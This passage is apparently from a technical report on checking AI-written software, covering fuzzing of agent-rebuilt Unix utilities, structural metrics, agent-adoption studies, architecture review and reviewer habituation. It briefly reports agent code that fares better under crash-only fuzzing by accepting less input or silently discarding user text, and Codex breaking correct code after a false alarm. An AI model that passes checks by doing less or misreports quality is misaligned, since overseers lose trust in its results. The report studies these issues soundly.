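Shafique and colleagues conclude that the AI-written utilities were typically as reliable as the originals and often more so, but more likely to hang. The claim about hangs is true only as a share of failures. Three of the five AI failures were hangs, compared with four of the 19 human ones, so the AI versions had fewer hangs in total. The difference in shares could easily be chance, because five failures picked at random from the 24 would include at least three hangs about 13% of the time.

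The causes of the hangs weaken the claim further. In the calculator `dc`, both versions hung because they accept the letters A to F as digits, so a random string such as "EEEEE" can become an enormous exponent. In `grep`, both versions hung in the same GNU library for matching text patterns. Only the hang in the indexing program `ptx` came from the agents' own algorithm, which took more than ten minutes on a 2.6 MB file with no line breaks because the work per word grew with the size of the file. The human-written `ptx` also hung, for a different reason.

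None of the three hangs in the AI code was an infinite loop, although Shafique and colleagues describe that code as prone to "hangs such as infinite loops". All three programs would have finished with enough time and memory. The only infinite loop among the seven hangs was in the human-written `ptx`.

### Fewer crashes by accepting less

The gap of 19 to 5 also needs some correction. Four of the human-written versions' failures have no counterpart in the AI versions because those versions accept less input:

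- The command shell `dash` crashed on a strange construction in which one block of inline text begins inside the marker for another. The AI version reports a syntax error instead.
- The original `tac`, which prints a file's lines in reverse order, crashed on some search patterns and hung on others. The AI version uses the same faulty library but a stricter pattern syntax, so it rejects those patterns first.
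- The file-transfer program `tnftp` crashed when a library tried to convert certain characters. The AI version never turns on support for them, and it silently discards any non-English letters that the user types at its prompt.

Rejecting a malformed pattern may well be an improvement. Discarding what the user types is a fault, but it improves the program's result when a fuzzer looks only for crashes. Missing features also improve the result, because code that doesn't exist can't crash.

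Without the library failures and the `dash` case, the count is 12 to 2, so the AI versions still look better. Some of the remaining differences reflect sound design. For example, the agents' `make` limits how deeply one definition can refer to another, while the original follows references until it runs out of memory for nested calls.

But eight of the 12 failures are in two utilities, `tnftp` and `less`, and two of those eight come from the same parsing defect. The human version did worse in four utilities and tied in six. If neither kind of program were more reliable, all four differences would favor the same kind one time in eight. Ten utilities are too few to settle the question, although the direction of the result is clear.

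The comparison also applies to a whole development process, in which the agents repeatedly audited their programs with sanitizers and similar tools before any fuzzing. In `less`, one of these tools reported more than 200 uses of memory that the program had never set. Code taken straight from a model, without these audits, might have done much worse.

### When a fuzzer stops finding anything new

A fuzzer never finishes, so somebody has to decide when to stop it. The number of runs is not much help by itself, even when it is as large as the 100 billion that Bun's team reported for its parsers. The Good-Turing estimate gives a better indication. It estimates the chance that the next input will show behavior that no earlier input showed:

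chance of something new ≈ (behaviors seen exactly once) ÷ (inputs tried)

Suppose a fuzzer has tried a million inputs and recorded the path each one took through the program. It has found 3,000 different paths, 50 of them only once. The estimate is 50 in a million, or one in 20,000.

This works because any of the million inputs could have come last. The last input would have found a new path only if no other input took the same path, which is true of exactly 50 inputs. If the next input resembles the earlier ones, its chance of finding a new path should also be about 50 in a million. At 1,000 inputs a second, the fuzzer would find a new path roughly every 20 seconds, so it would be too early to stop.

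*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that if no error has appeared, this estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one, because an error would itself be something new. This holds only if the fuzzer can recognize the error. It would miss, for example, a wrong total calculated along a familiar path.

For a clean run of a million inputs, the 3/*n* rule gives a lower ceiling on the failure rate, three in a million. Good-Turing is therefore more useful for deciding whether to continue than for bounding the failure rate. It can also be too optimistic, because the estimate is zero if the fuzzer has seen every path it found at least twice, even though other paths may remain undiscovered.

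The calculation assumes that the chance of each behavior stays the same, but a coverage-guided fuzzer changes its inputs in response to what it finds. If a million inputs have all failed the image viewer's first check, the estimate will be close to zero. Once a mutation gets the four bytes right, though, the fuzzer starts mutating that input and finds hundreds of new paths. *STADS* (2018) found that this bias was large early in a campaign and shrank as discoveries slowed. Even so, a slow period is reassuring only if the fuzzer isn't stuck at such a check.

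Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the inputs that the fuzzer can produce. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) note that other methods found large numbers of bugs in GCC and LLVM after Csmith had apparently stopped finding them. The compilers still had bugs that only programs beyond Csmith's range could trigger.

### What people still have to do

Someone has to build the harness, the code and environment that feed inputs to the program and monitor the result. Random text typed into a command shell can reboot the machine, so Shafique and colleagues ran such Linux utilities in containers. They also had to add commands to quit interactive programs, since a program waiting for more input looks just like one that has hung.

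They examined the reported hangs by hand, replaying those from AFL++ with longer time limits. Hangs can't be sharply distinguished from slow runs. In `grep`, each additional plus sign in a row can double the memory a pattern needs, so a pattern with 27 of them may need more than 100 GB. The run would finish if memory were unlimited, but on a real computer the system kills it first. It is reasonable to call this a hang, but a person has to choose the limit.

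False alarms are a bigger problem in differential fuzzing. *XLA from the Trenches* (2026), an account of testing a compiler for machine-learning programs, reports that early runs produced far more false alarms than real bugs. Some inputs were invalid, such as negative numbers passed to a square-root operation, and some differences were harmless rounding. The account warns that even a 5% rate of false alarms will make engineers ignore the reports.

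An agent that receives a false alarm may try to repair code that was already correct. In Regehr's project, one reduced test program accidentally contained undefined behavior, and Codex went badly wrong trying to make the compiler handle it. Regehr noticed and discarded the change.

Agents that do the fuzzing themselves also need direction. *XLA from the Trenches* reports that they tended to look for crashes, which are easy to recognize, and could quickly fill reviewers' time with minor fixes. People had to steer them toward bugs that silently produce wrong results.

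Finally, someone has to decide which bugs matter. The GNU library's developers treat the extreme memory use behind the `grep` hang as a bug but not as a security vulnerability. That seems fair for a person searching files on a laptop, but if a website lets strangers enter search patterns, the same bug could let one visitor bring down the server.

Compiler specialists also disagree about this. Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019) report that some, including some reviewers of their paper, regard any silent mistranslation as a "ticking bomb". Others doubt that the bugs fuzzers find in mature compilers are worth fixing, at least when the compiled software isn't critical.

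## Repository studies and benchmarks of software structure

Fuzzers and property-based tests run a program and check what it does. But two programs can behave identically while one is much harder to change because of its structure, which is what an architecture review examines. Tools can measure some aspects of structure automatically, and researchers have used them to compare hundreds of projects before and after their developers adopted coding agents.

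### A dependency cycle that no test reports

Suppose the shop's program has three modules, or separate parts. The `orders` module calls `payments` to charge the customer. After the charge, `payments` calls `notifications` to email a receipt, and `notifications` calls `orders` to look up what the customer bought. The dependencies form a cycle:

`orders` → `payments` → `notifications` → `orders`

The customer pays once and gets the right receipt, so every test passes. An engineer then rearranges the code so that `orders` calls `payments`, waits for the charge to succeed and then sends the list of items to `notifications`. This removes the cycle without changing how the software behaves, so no test of behavior could detect the cycle.

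The difference matters when the shop wants to use `payments` in a second product that sells subscriptions. In the first version, `payments` needs `notifications`, which needs `orders`, so the engineers have to bring all three modules along or untangle them first. A tool that reads the code's import statements can find the cycle in seconds. (Some languages, such as Go, refuse to compile packages that import one another in a circle, but Java allows it.)

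Tools can look for several such features:

| Feature | What the tool looks for | Why it can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency cycle | Parts that depend on one another in a circle | Nobody can reuse or replace one part without the others |
| Hub-like component | A part that uses many others and that many others use | Changes in many places can spread through it |
| Oversized or "god" component | A part with far more code than the rest | People working on unrelated features keep editing the same part |
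| Unstable dependency | A part that relies on one more likely to change than itself | Changes spread to parts that should rarely need any |
| Duplication | Near-identical blocks of code | A programmer may fix one copy and miss the others |
| Complexity | Functions with many branches | People find them hard to follow, and testers have more paths to cover |

The first four are called architectural smells because they often make a system harder to change but are not faults in themselves. Cyclomatic complexity, the usual measure of complexity, is one plus the number of decision points in a function.

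For unstable dependencies, tools calculate each part's instability:

instability = outgoing dependencies ÷ (incoming + outgoing dependencies)

Suppose nine modules use a tax module, and the tax module uses only a promotions module. The tax module's instability is 0.1. If the promotions module uses nine other modules and only the tax module uses it, its instability is 0.9. A change in any of the modules it uses could force a change in the promotions module, which could then affect the tax module and everything that relies on it.

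People still have to choose the thresholds, such as how much code makes a component oversized. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 sources, cites research showing that tools often disagree about what counts as technical debt, or design shortcuts that make later changes harder.

### Established projects before and after adopting agents

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, counted architectural smells in 151 open-source Java projects. They identified 74 adopters of AI agents from traces such as a configuration file with instructions for the agent or a line crediting it as co-author of a change. The other 77 projects were controls, matched to adopters on features such as size and popularity. They used a tool called Arcan to analyze monthly snapshots of each project, from six months before adoption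 to six months after.

The study uses a difference-in-differences design. If smells rose by 5% among adopters and by 4% among controls over the same months, the estimated effect of adoption would be about 1%. This assumes that the two groups would have changed at the same rate without adoption. That can't be proved, but the groups did follow similar paths before adoption.

Adoption barely changed the number of smells, with an estimated increase of 1.1% (*p* = 0.82). If adoption had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 82% of the time. The amount of code grew by 12.8% relative to the controls (*p* = 0.003). Smell density, the number of smells per thousand lines, fell by 6.7%.

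That fall doesn't mean that agents improved the architecture. Consider a project with 45,000 lines and 135 smells, or 3 per thousand lines. If its code grows by 12.8% and its smells by 1.1%, it will have about 50,800 lines and 136 or 137 smells, or 2.7 per thousand. Its density has fallen by 10%, although nobody has removed a single smell. (Larsen and Moghaddam's figure is lower than 10% partly because of a statistical adjustment for projects with no smells. Without the adjustment, they estimate a fall of 13%.)

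The finding that the number of smells "barely changed" is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%, so smells could have grown almost as fast as the code. Most of the smells counted were dependency cycles, which averaged 333 per snapshot, compared with fewer than ten for any other smell. The number of unstable dependencies rose by 5.8%, but this was no longer statistically significant once Larsen and Moghaddam corrected for testing four kinds of smell. They also had to leave out 24 projects that Arcan couldn't analyze, often because the project was large and the analysis ran out of memory.

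*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with a similar design, found much worse results for agents. It compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. It used SonarQube, which scans for likely bugs, security weaknesses and code that is hard to maintain. After adoption, SonarQube's warnings rose by 30% and total complexity by 41%, and both stayed high. Projects also added more code, but this gain was statistically significant only in the first two months.

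Both results can be true because they concern different levels of the code. Suppose an agent adds 15 special cases for discounts to the function that charges a customer. The function becomes much more complex, and SonarQube may issue new warnings. But `payments` still depends on the same modules, so the number of dependency cycles stays the same. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest this explanation but did not test it. They cite research that found a third of static-analysis warnings never occurred together with an architectural smell.

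Code growth explains part of the rise in warnings. In a second model by He and colleagues, which tracked each codebase's size from month to month, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, though complexity was still about 9% higher. Larsen and Moghaddam argue that warnings grew faster than the code, by 30% compared with 28.6%. But 28.6% is the increase in lines added per month, not in codebase size, so it can't support their argument.

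The projects also differed. Nearly half of those in the Cursor study were written mainly in TypeScript, and the median project was less than a year and a half old, while the Java projects were over six years old on average. Most of the projects in the Cursor study adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, when agents were less capable.

Studies like these cover real teams, including whatever reviews and tests those teams already use. But they can only detect adoption that leaves a trace, such as a configuration file, so they may count a project that tried an agent once and miss one that uses agents every day. Larsen and Moghaddam found signs of AI use in 8 of their 90 original controls. They also followed projects for only six months after adoption, and the smell density of adopters was still falling relative to the controls at the end of that period. Most importantly, these projects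 already had an architecture before they adopted agents, so the results may not apply to systems that agents design from the start.

### Agents that build on their own code

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents build 36 programs from scratch, each over three to eight rounds, for a total of 196 rounds. Each round added requirements, and the agent began a new session with only its earlier code to work from. In one task, the agent first wrote a tool that searches Python files for text. Later rounds required support for other programming languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic corrections. An agent that had designed its first version only for Python would have to redo much of it.

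The requirements described only what a user would see, so the agent had to choose the internal design. Hidden tests checked each round, and the agent never saw the results. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, agents also built on their own work, but they started from existing projects, whose human developers had already made the main design decisions.

Orlanski and colleagues tracked two measures of structure. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. To calculate it, they first give each function a weight:

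weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = weight of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ weight of all functions

For example, suppose a program has three functions of complexity 4 and 25 lines each, and one of complexity 12 and 100 lines. The small functions weigh 20 each and the large one weighs 120, so erosion is 120/180, or 0.67. Splitting the large function into simple ones would reduce erosion to zero without changing what the program does. Reducing its complexity from 12 to 10 would also reduce erosion to zero, but would hardly make the program easier to maintain.

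None of the 15 models completed a whole program without failing a test. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test, including those carried over from earlier rounds, in 14.8% of rounds. It passed all the core-feature tests in 66.8% of rounds. Newer models may do better.

Erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 increased from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight rounds, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. It handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, where one shared helper function would have been enough. Each pair was a reasonable small addition, so a reviewer who saw only one change at a time might well have approved them all.

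Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 Python projects by human developers. Erosion averaged 0.34 in these projects and 0.68 in the agents' programs, and verbosity averaged 0.19 and 0.44 respectively. Erosion grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs, but this difference is hard to interpret. A step for an agent was a whole round of new requirements, whereas a step for a human project was the gap between two commits sampled from its history, which could contain almost any amount of work. The human projects were also ones that people had kept maintaining, and abandoned ones might look worse.

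Nobody else touches the code in a benchmark like this, so it can show that the agent's decisions cause the decline. It doesn't test what would happen on a team where a programmer notices the 240-line function and asks for it to be split up.

### What instructions and an AI reviewer change

Orlanski and colleagues tried a prompt that told agents to avoid oversized functions, heavy nesting and unnecessary checks. GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But its code still got worse from round to round, and the number of rounds in which it passed every test fell from 29 to 18. That number fell by three for GPT 5.4 and stayed the same for GPT 5.3 Codex. Some of the drop could be chance, because they reported only one run for each combination of model and prompt.

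Sagenschneider (2026) tested instructions in more depth in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 made 60 successive changes to one function of a web application, each adding or revising a business rule. They worked on two versions of the application, one built with Spring and the other with OfficeFloor. In Spring, a common Java framework, programmers add a rule by writing more statements in an existing function. In OfficeFloor, they add a new function for each rule and connect it to the others.

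There were five conditions, with ten runs of each version under each one:

1. The agent received only the change request.
2. The prompt also asked for well-structured code in plain language.
3. An automatic check could require one round of restructuring if a change scored badly.
4. The prompt included the formula that the check used to score structure.
5. A second agent reviewed each change for structure, and the first agent then acted on the review.

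The total complexity of the finished programs varied by only 7 to 20%, depending on the measure, but the complexity ended up in different places. With no extra instructions, the busiest file in the Spring version received 34% of all changes. With the formula, its share was 12%, close to OfficeFloor's 11% with no extra instructions. The first four conditions made little difference to how OfficeFloor's code was spread out, but the AI reviewer brought related functions together and raised the busiest file's share to 15%.

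Adding the formula or the reviewer often made the code less correct. In the last 12 changes, agents working on the Spring version passed every test so far 27% of the time with no extra instructions, but 3% of the time with either the formula or the reviewer. For OfficeFloor, the reviewer lowered the rate from 33% to 13%. These averages are unreliable because most runs scored either near zero or fairly high. In the Spring version, the share of runs that scored zero rose from three in ten to eight in ten.

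The agents got the new rule right at least 98% of the time in every condition, and mostly failed by breaking earlier rules. The reviewer assessed structure, but it was still a step check because it examined one change at a time and didn't have the full set of tests. A team that uses such a reviewer should rerun all the tests after every repair the reviewer prompts.

### Checking code against a team's own rules

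Arcan can find a dependency, but it can't determine whether the team wanted it. If the team writes a rule such as "`payments` must not import `notifications`", a program can check every import against it. Many teams now write such rules in context files, which coding agents read at the start of each session.

In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked context files from 3,346 open-source projects against the code. Of the 41,090 references to files and folders in these context files, an estimated 2.2% were wrong, compared with 3.5% in the same projects' README files, which are written for people. When a correct reference later became outdated, developers fixed it 61% of the time, usually in the same change that moved the code.

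Rules about dependencies were less reliable. Ghimire and Damian found 184 that a program could check, and the code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day someone wrote them down. Older code usually caused the violations, and nearly all of these rules stayed broken. The real share is probably higher, because the import checker had missed a violation in 5 of 40 sampled rules that seemed to hold. If it missed violations at the same rate in all 129 such rules, about 27% of the 184 were broken from the start.

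A rule that the code already breaks gives an agent conflicting guidance, since the file forbids a dependency that the surrounding code uses. The rule may also describe a design that the team is still working toward. Someone has to decide whether to repair the code, list the old violations as exceptions or drop the rule. An automatic check can then stop new violations.

So far, new violations seem rare. Ghimire and Damian looked at 7,480 changes to code covered by such rules and found that 0.29% of agent-assisted changes broke one, compared with 0.16% of the others. That is about 5 violations in 1,728 changes and 9 in 5,752, too few to tell whether agents break the rules more often. The study also identified agent-assisted changes by visible traces of AI use, so some of the other changes probably involved an agent too.

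### Do these measures predict later failures or costs?

A structural measure is useful as a check only if bad scores mean trouble later. Orlanski and colleagues tested this by correlating the state of the code after one round with the results of the next:

| Measure after one round | Correlation with next round's pass rate | Correlation with next round's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
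| Duplication | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Erosion barely predicts whether the agent will pass the next round's tests. Lines of code predict the cost of the next change better than erosion does. Based on squared correlations, lines of code account for about 25% of the variation in cost, and erosion accounts for about 3%.

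He and his colleagues found some evidence that poor quality slows work down. In the projects they studied, increases in warnings or complexity were followed by fewer lines of new code the next month. But lines added are an imperfect measure of progress, since a month spent simplifying a program may add hardly any.

Sagenschneider compared costs directly and found that each change to the more concentrated Spring version cost $0.15 less on average and took 48 seconds less. A new agent that read the finished code also recovered slightly more of the business rules from the Spring version. Sagenschneider works for OfficeFloor, so these findings go against the author's interest.

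But they don't prove that concentrated code is cheaper. Spring is much more widely used than OfficeFloor, so the model had probably seen far more of it in training. Within the Spring version, the formula that spread the code out also reduced the cost per change from $1.64 to $1.51 and helped the new agent recover more rules, though each change took longer. Sagenschneider suggests that 60 changes may be too few for the harm from concentrated code to appear, but thinks the data slightly support the view that these measures matter less than engineers tend to assume.

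Larsen and Moghaddam cite earlier research that links architectural smells to code that is harder to maintain. But neither they nor He and colleagues checked whether smells or warnings in AI-written code led to more failures for users, so a bad score is a reason to look at the design, not proof that something is wrong with it. The cycle between `orders`, `payments` and `notifications` may cause the shop few problems until it wants to sell subscriptions, and a tool that reads imports can't detect those plans.

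## Architecture review by people, and studies of how reviewers behave

Somebody has to ask the shop's owners whether they want to sell subscriptions, and an architecture review is a good time to do so. *The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method* (Kazman, Klein and colleagues, 1998) describes one of the most popular review methods, usually called ATAM. ATAM requires only a description of the design, so a team can use it before any code exists.

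### How an ATAM review works

Kazman, Klein and Clements (2000), in *ATAM*, divide the review into nine steps, which come down to five activities:

1. The project manager explains what the business needs from the system, and the architect presents the design.
2. A small group lists the qualities that matter, such as speed, availability, security and ease of change. The group turns each one into concrete scenarios and ranks them by importance and difficulty.
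3. The architect traces the highest-ranked scenarios through the design while evaluators ask questions and record risks and tradeoffs.
4. A larger group, including users, testers and the people who will maintain the system, suggests more scenarios and votes on them. The evaluators trace the winners in the same way.
5. The evaluators report their findings.

A scenario specifies an event, the conditions under which it occurs, and an observable or measurable response. Kazman and colleagues reject requirements such as "The architecture shall be modifiable and robust" because no evidence could show that a system fails to meet them. Their example scenarios include moving to a new operating system with less than a person-year of work. Some scenarios describe ordinary use and others describe expected changes. A few are deliberately extreme, such as losing half the servers at once, because extreme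 cases tend to expose unstated assumptions.

Writing scenarios can change people's minds about what matters. In one example from Kazman and colleagues, the participants began with security and ease of change as their main goals, and had added speed and availability by the time they had worked out the scenarios.

The method takes a lot of people's time. In slides on the method, Bass, Clements and Kazman advise bringing in 12 to 15 stakeholders to evaluate a large, critical system.

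### An hour without the payment provider

Suppose a coding agent has proposed a design for the shop. The shop has 25 worker processes, and each handles one customer request at a time, whether the customer is looking at a product or paying. The payment function waits up to 30 seconds for the provider's reply, and the retry function makes up to three attempts. If all three fail, the charge goes into a queue, which a separate program later processes one charge at a time, at about two seconds each.

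The owners rank this scenario high: on a busy evening, with 20 orders a minute, the payment provider stops replying for an hour. Customers must still be able to browse and place orders, nobody may pay twice, and the shop must process all the delayed payments within 30 minutes of the provider coming back.

The reviewers follow one order through the design. The worker handling it waits for three attempts of 30 seconds each, or 90 seconds. At 20 orders a minute, customers trying to pay would occupy 20 × 1.5 = 30 workers on average, but the shop has only 25. The 25th order arrives after 75 seconds, before the first worker is free again, and from then on the shop can't even show anyone a product page.

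If the payment function waited only 5 seconds, each order would hold a worker for 15 seconds, and paying customers would occupy about five workers. But the provider sometimes takes 8 seconds to complete a charge. The shop would treat these slow charges as failed and retry them, so it would rely more on its idempotency keys to prevent double charges.

After an hour, the queue holds 1,200 charges. At two seconds each, they take 40 minutes, which misses the target. Processing them two at a time would take 20 minutes.

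ATAM sorts such findings into four kinds:

| Kind of finding | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | A decision that may cause trouble, or one that nobody has made | Browsing and paying share the same workers; nobody has decided whether to ship goods before the delayed charge succeeds |
| Sensitivity point | A setting that strongly affects one quality | The number of charges the queue program handles at once determines how long the backlog lasts |
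| Tradeoff point | A setting that improves one quality and harms another | A shorter wait keeps the shop open but leaves more charges with an unknown outcome |
| Non-risk | A sound decision that depends on an assumption | One key per order prevents double charges, provided that the queue empties within 24 hours |

The last row shows why evaluators also write down what is right with a design. The assumption about the keys holds during a one-hour outage but would fail in an extreme scenario with a 30-hour outage.

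A reviewer who reads one change at a time would probably miss the blocked workers. The 30-second wait, the three attempts and the 25 workers could have come from three changes made weeks apart, and each number is reasonable by itself. A tool that reads imports would miss the problem too. An end-to-end test with a provider that never replies would expose the fault if simulated customers kept arriving at a realistic rate, but somebody would first have to think of the scenario and build the shop.

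The review examines a description of the system, so it can miss places where the code departs from the design. If the design calls for one key per order and the code creates a new key for each attempt, reviewers will approve the design and customers will still pay twice. Kazman and colleagues note that when a system already exists, a team often has to extract its real architecture from the code before starting the review.

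### How often reviewers look beyond the change

Many teams never hold an architecture review and rely on code review, in which a colleague reads each proposed change (a pull request) before it joins the main code. A reviewer can in principle consider the whole system while reading one change. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, measured one sign of this: how often reviewers name existing code that the change doesn't touch.

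Farrag collected 92,042 comments that reviewers had left on specific lines of agents' pull requests in 2,034 open-source projects. A program searched each project's files and functions for the names mentioned in the comments. One reviewer's entire comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function," which referred the agent to a function in a file that the pull request didn't change.

The program found such a reference in 6.5% of comments. When it looked up the same names in unrelated projects of similar size, it found matches for only 1.1 to 1.4% of comments, so coincidence explains little of the result. To measure the program's errors, Farrag had three language models judge a sample of comments, and people checked some of the models' labels. By these labels, 82% of the references that the program reported in comments on agents' changes were real, but it found only 59% of the real ones. Adjusting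 for both errors puts the true share at roughly one comment in ten.

Reviewers mentioned code outside the change more often in larger projects. They did so at a similar rate whether or not the change showed any trace of an agent, so the narrow focus seems to be a feature of code review in general. Farrag also cites earlier research on human teams, in which developers discussed a change's architectural effects only about a third of the time, even when the change significantly altered the module structure.

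The measure is a rough guide to whether reviewers think about the system. A reviewer may read ten other files and comment on none of them. The question "What happens if the provider is down?" would not count because it mentions no file or function, even though it is the question that would lead a reviewer to the blocked workers.

### Rising approval and shorter comments

Reviewers may also read less carefully as they get used to an agent. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on open-source projects in 2025, and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

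The share of reviews that approved the change rose from 30.1% in the early half to 36.8% in the late half. Both shares are low because many reviews contain only comments. Between the first and last tenth of reviews, ordered by the reviewer's experience, the number of comments per review fell by 22% and the number of words by 28%. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute to longer queues.

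They think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers check less carefully after many good experiences. The main alternative is that the agents improved, since their makers updated them during the year. In that case, approving more changes would be reasonable.

Yu and colleagues offer two arguments against this alternative. First, reviewers whose approval rate rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers who find fewer faults write fewer comments even when they read just as carefully. Second, approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months. This makes it unlikely that reviewers had become more lenient about everything, but we would also expect it if only the agents' code had improved.

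Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the code's quality, so their study can't separate the two explanations. Researchers could separate them by planting the same kinds of fault in early and late changes. A falling detection rate would then be direct evidence of habituation.

Other studies disagree about whether agents' changes get less attention from reviewers. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), developers closed most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI without explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five agents drew more comments on average than changes written by people. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organizations, AI-written changes were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review, but weighting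 the results by contributor removed the gap. This suggests that much of the difference comes from who uses AI rather than how reviewers react to it.

### Twice the output at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a software company's internal records, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Its first author, He, also led the earlier study of Cursor. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked for twice as many pull requests per engineer to be merged into the main code within a year.

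| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a review comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, though not all of the increase came from AI. He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same month and attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI use. Total volume tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The typical reviewer commented on as many pull requests as before and approved the additional ones without comment.

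He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that never merged rose from 9% to 15%. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality anyway, because a team that approves changes more readily can merge worse code at the same rate.

Reverts, which undo earlier changes, are more informative. They made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes merged. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse. Their data support this, because reverts should have risen if the new code had often broken things in ways people noticed quickly.

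The number of bad changes can grow even when the revert rate stays flat. A company that reverts 1% of its changes will revert ten a month if it makes 1,000 and 31 if it makes 3,100, and its users may experience about three times as many faults.

Reverts also miss most architectural faults, because somebody has to notice the problem, trace it to one change and decide that undoing it is the best repair. In the shop's case, nobody would notice the blocked workers until the provider's first long outage. The cause would then be a combination of three changes, and the likely repair would be a new change with a shorter wait, so the revert rate would stay the same. He and colleagues likewise say that their measures miss incidents and maintainability problems.

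### Reviewing a system that agents write

If people can't read every change carefully, they have to choose what to read closely. A team can adapt architecture review to this in four ways.

**People can review the plan before the agent writes code.** The agent describes the modules, the data each one owns and what happens when an outside service fails. People then trace the most important scenarios through the plan. Changing the shop's 30-second wait at this stage means editing one line of a document. Somebody still has to check later that the code follows the plan. The agents that rebuilt `less` planned its incremental scrolling correctly but never wrote it.

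**A program can enforce fixed module boundaries.** *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) gives the example of a web application in which only the data module may access the database. A user asks an agent to speed up the product catalog. The agent adds a cache and fills it by querying the database directly from another module. The new code passes the tests, runs faster and looks harmless in review. An automatic check that lets only the data module import the database library would block it.

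*Beyond the 'Diff'* also proposes recording an agent's plans and actions, and alerting a reviewer when a stated intention conflicts with a rule. The proposal is untested and would catch only intentions that the agent writes down. Boundary rules would also miss the shop's blocked workers, because that problem involves no forbidden import.

**Reviewers should read the riskiest code in full.** For the shop, the code identified by the ranked scenarios would include the payment function, the retry function and the queue. Some projects already seem to give riskier changes more attention. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, in projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agents' test changes, 41% of their refactoring changes and 25% of their bug fixes had no review. The refactoring figure is a concern because refactoring rearranges code without changing what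 it does, and tests of behavior can't detect damage to the architecture.

**Reviewers can read the riskiest files and sample the rest at random.** Suppose the system has 2,000 files, the team can read 100, and two of the 60 payment files contain a serious fault. A random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including at least one of the faulty files. If the team instead reads all 60 payment files and a random 40 of the others, it will read both faulty files. A fault in the random 40 could show that the team misjudged where the risks lie. But if all 40 are clean, about 7% of the remaining files could still contain a fault that the reader would recognize.

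He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. Yu and colleagues suggest countering habituation by rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by one person. Neither group tested its advice.

### Language models as design reviewers

A language model can do parts of an architecture review cheaply. Kakran, Miryala and Vaidyanathan (2026), in *Agents as Architecture Evaluators*, collected 39 published evaluations by people, 18 using ATAM and 21 using an older method. They gave agents a structured summary of each system without the human evaluators' findings. The agents played the customer, manager, architect and evaluation team, and together wrote a report. The reports scored 4.5 out of 5 for relevance and 3.9 for completeness, and each took less than five minutes and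 cost less than $0.50 to produce.

The five minutes don't include preparing the summary. The summary came from a paper by people who had already evaluated the system, so they may have described the parts that turned out to matter. The simulated customer is a bigger limitation, because it answers questions from the written description. A real shop owner might mention a promise of same-day delivery that isn't in any document, and that promise would change the decision about shipping goods before payment.

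*Supporting architecture evaluation for ATAM scenarios with LLMs* (Capilla, Díaz-Pace and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's Copilot with student teams that had carried out ATAM reviews. It left out two of the nine teams because their scenarios were poor. Copilot listed more tradeoffs than the students in all seven remaining cases, and more risks in most of them.

A longer list is not necessarily better. One student team recorded a single tradeoff, between security and performance, while Copilot listed six. Two of the six involved cost or usability, which the students had been told to ignore. Capilla and colleagues did not grade how serious the risks were or check whether the tradeoffs were accurate. Students are also a weak standard of comparison. A team can reasonably use a model to suggest scenarios and risks that people have overlooked, but people who know the business should rank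 them. If the same model also wrote the design, common-mode errors are also a concern.

We know of no controlled study that measures whether architecture review, by people or by models, prevents failures in systems built by AI. The nearest evidence is from code review of human-written software. Farrag cites studies in which modules had more defects after release if few of their changes had been reviewed, or if many of the reviewers had no expertise in the module. These are correlations, and they don't show what a review of the whole design would add. A trial could give several teams the same agents and requirements, hold an ATAM review for half of the teams, and then test every finished system with the same outages and new requirements.

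## Expert judgment of finished work that passed its tests

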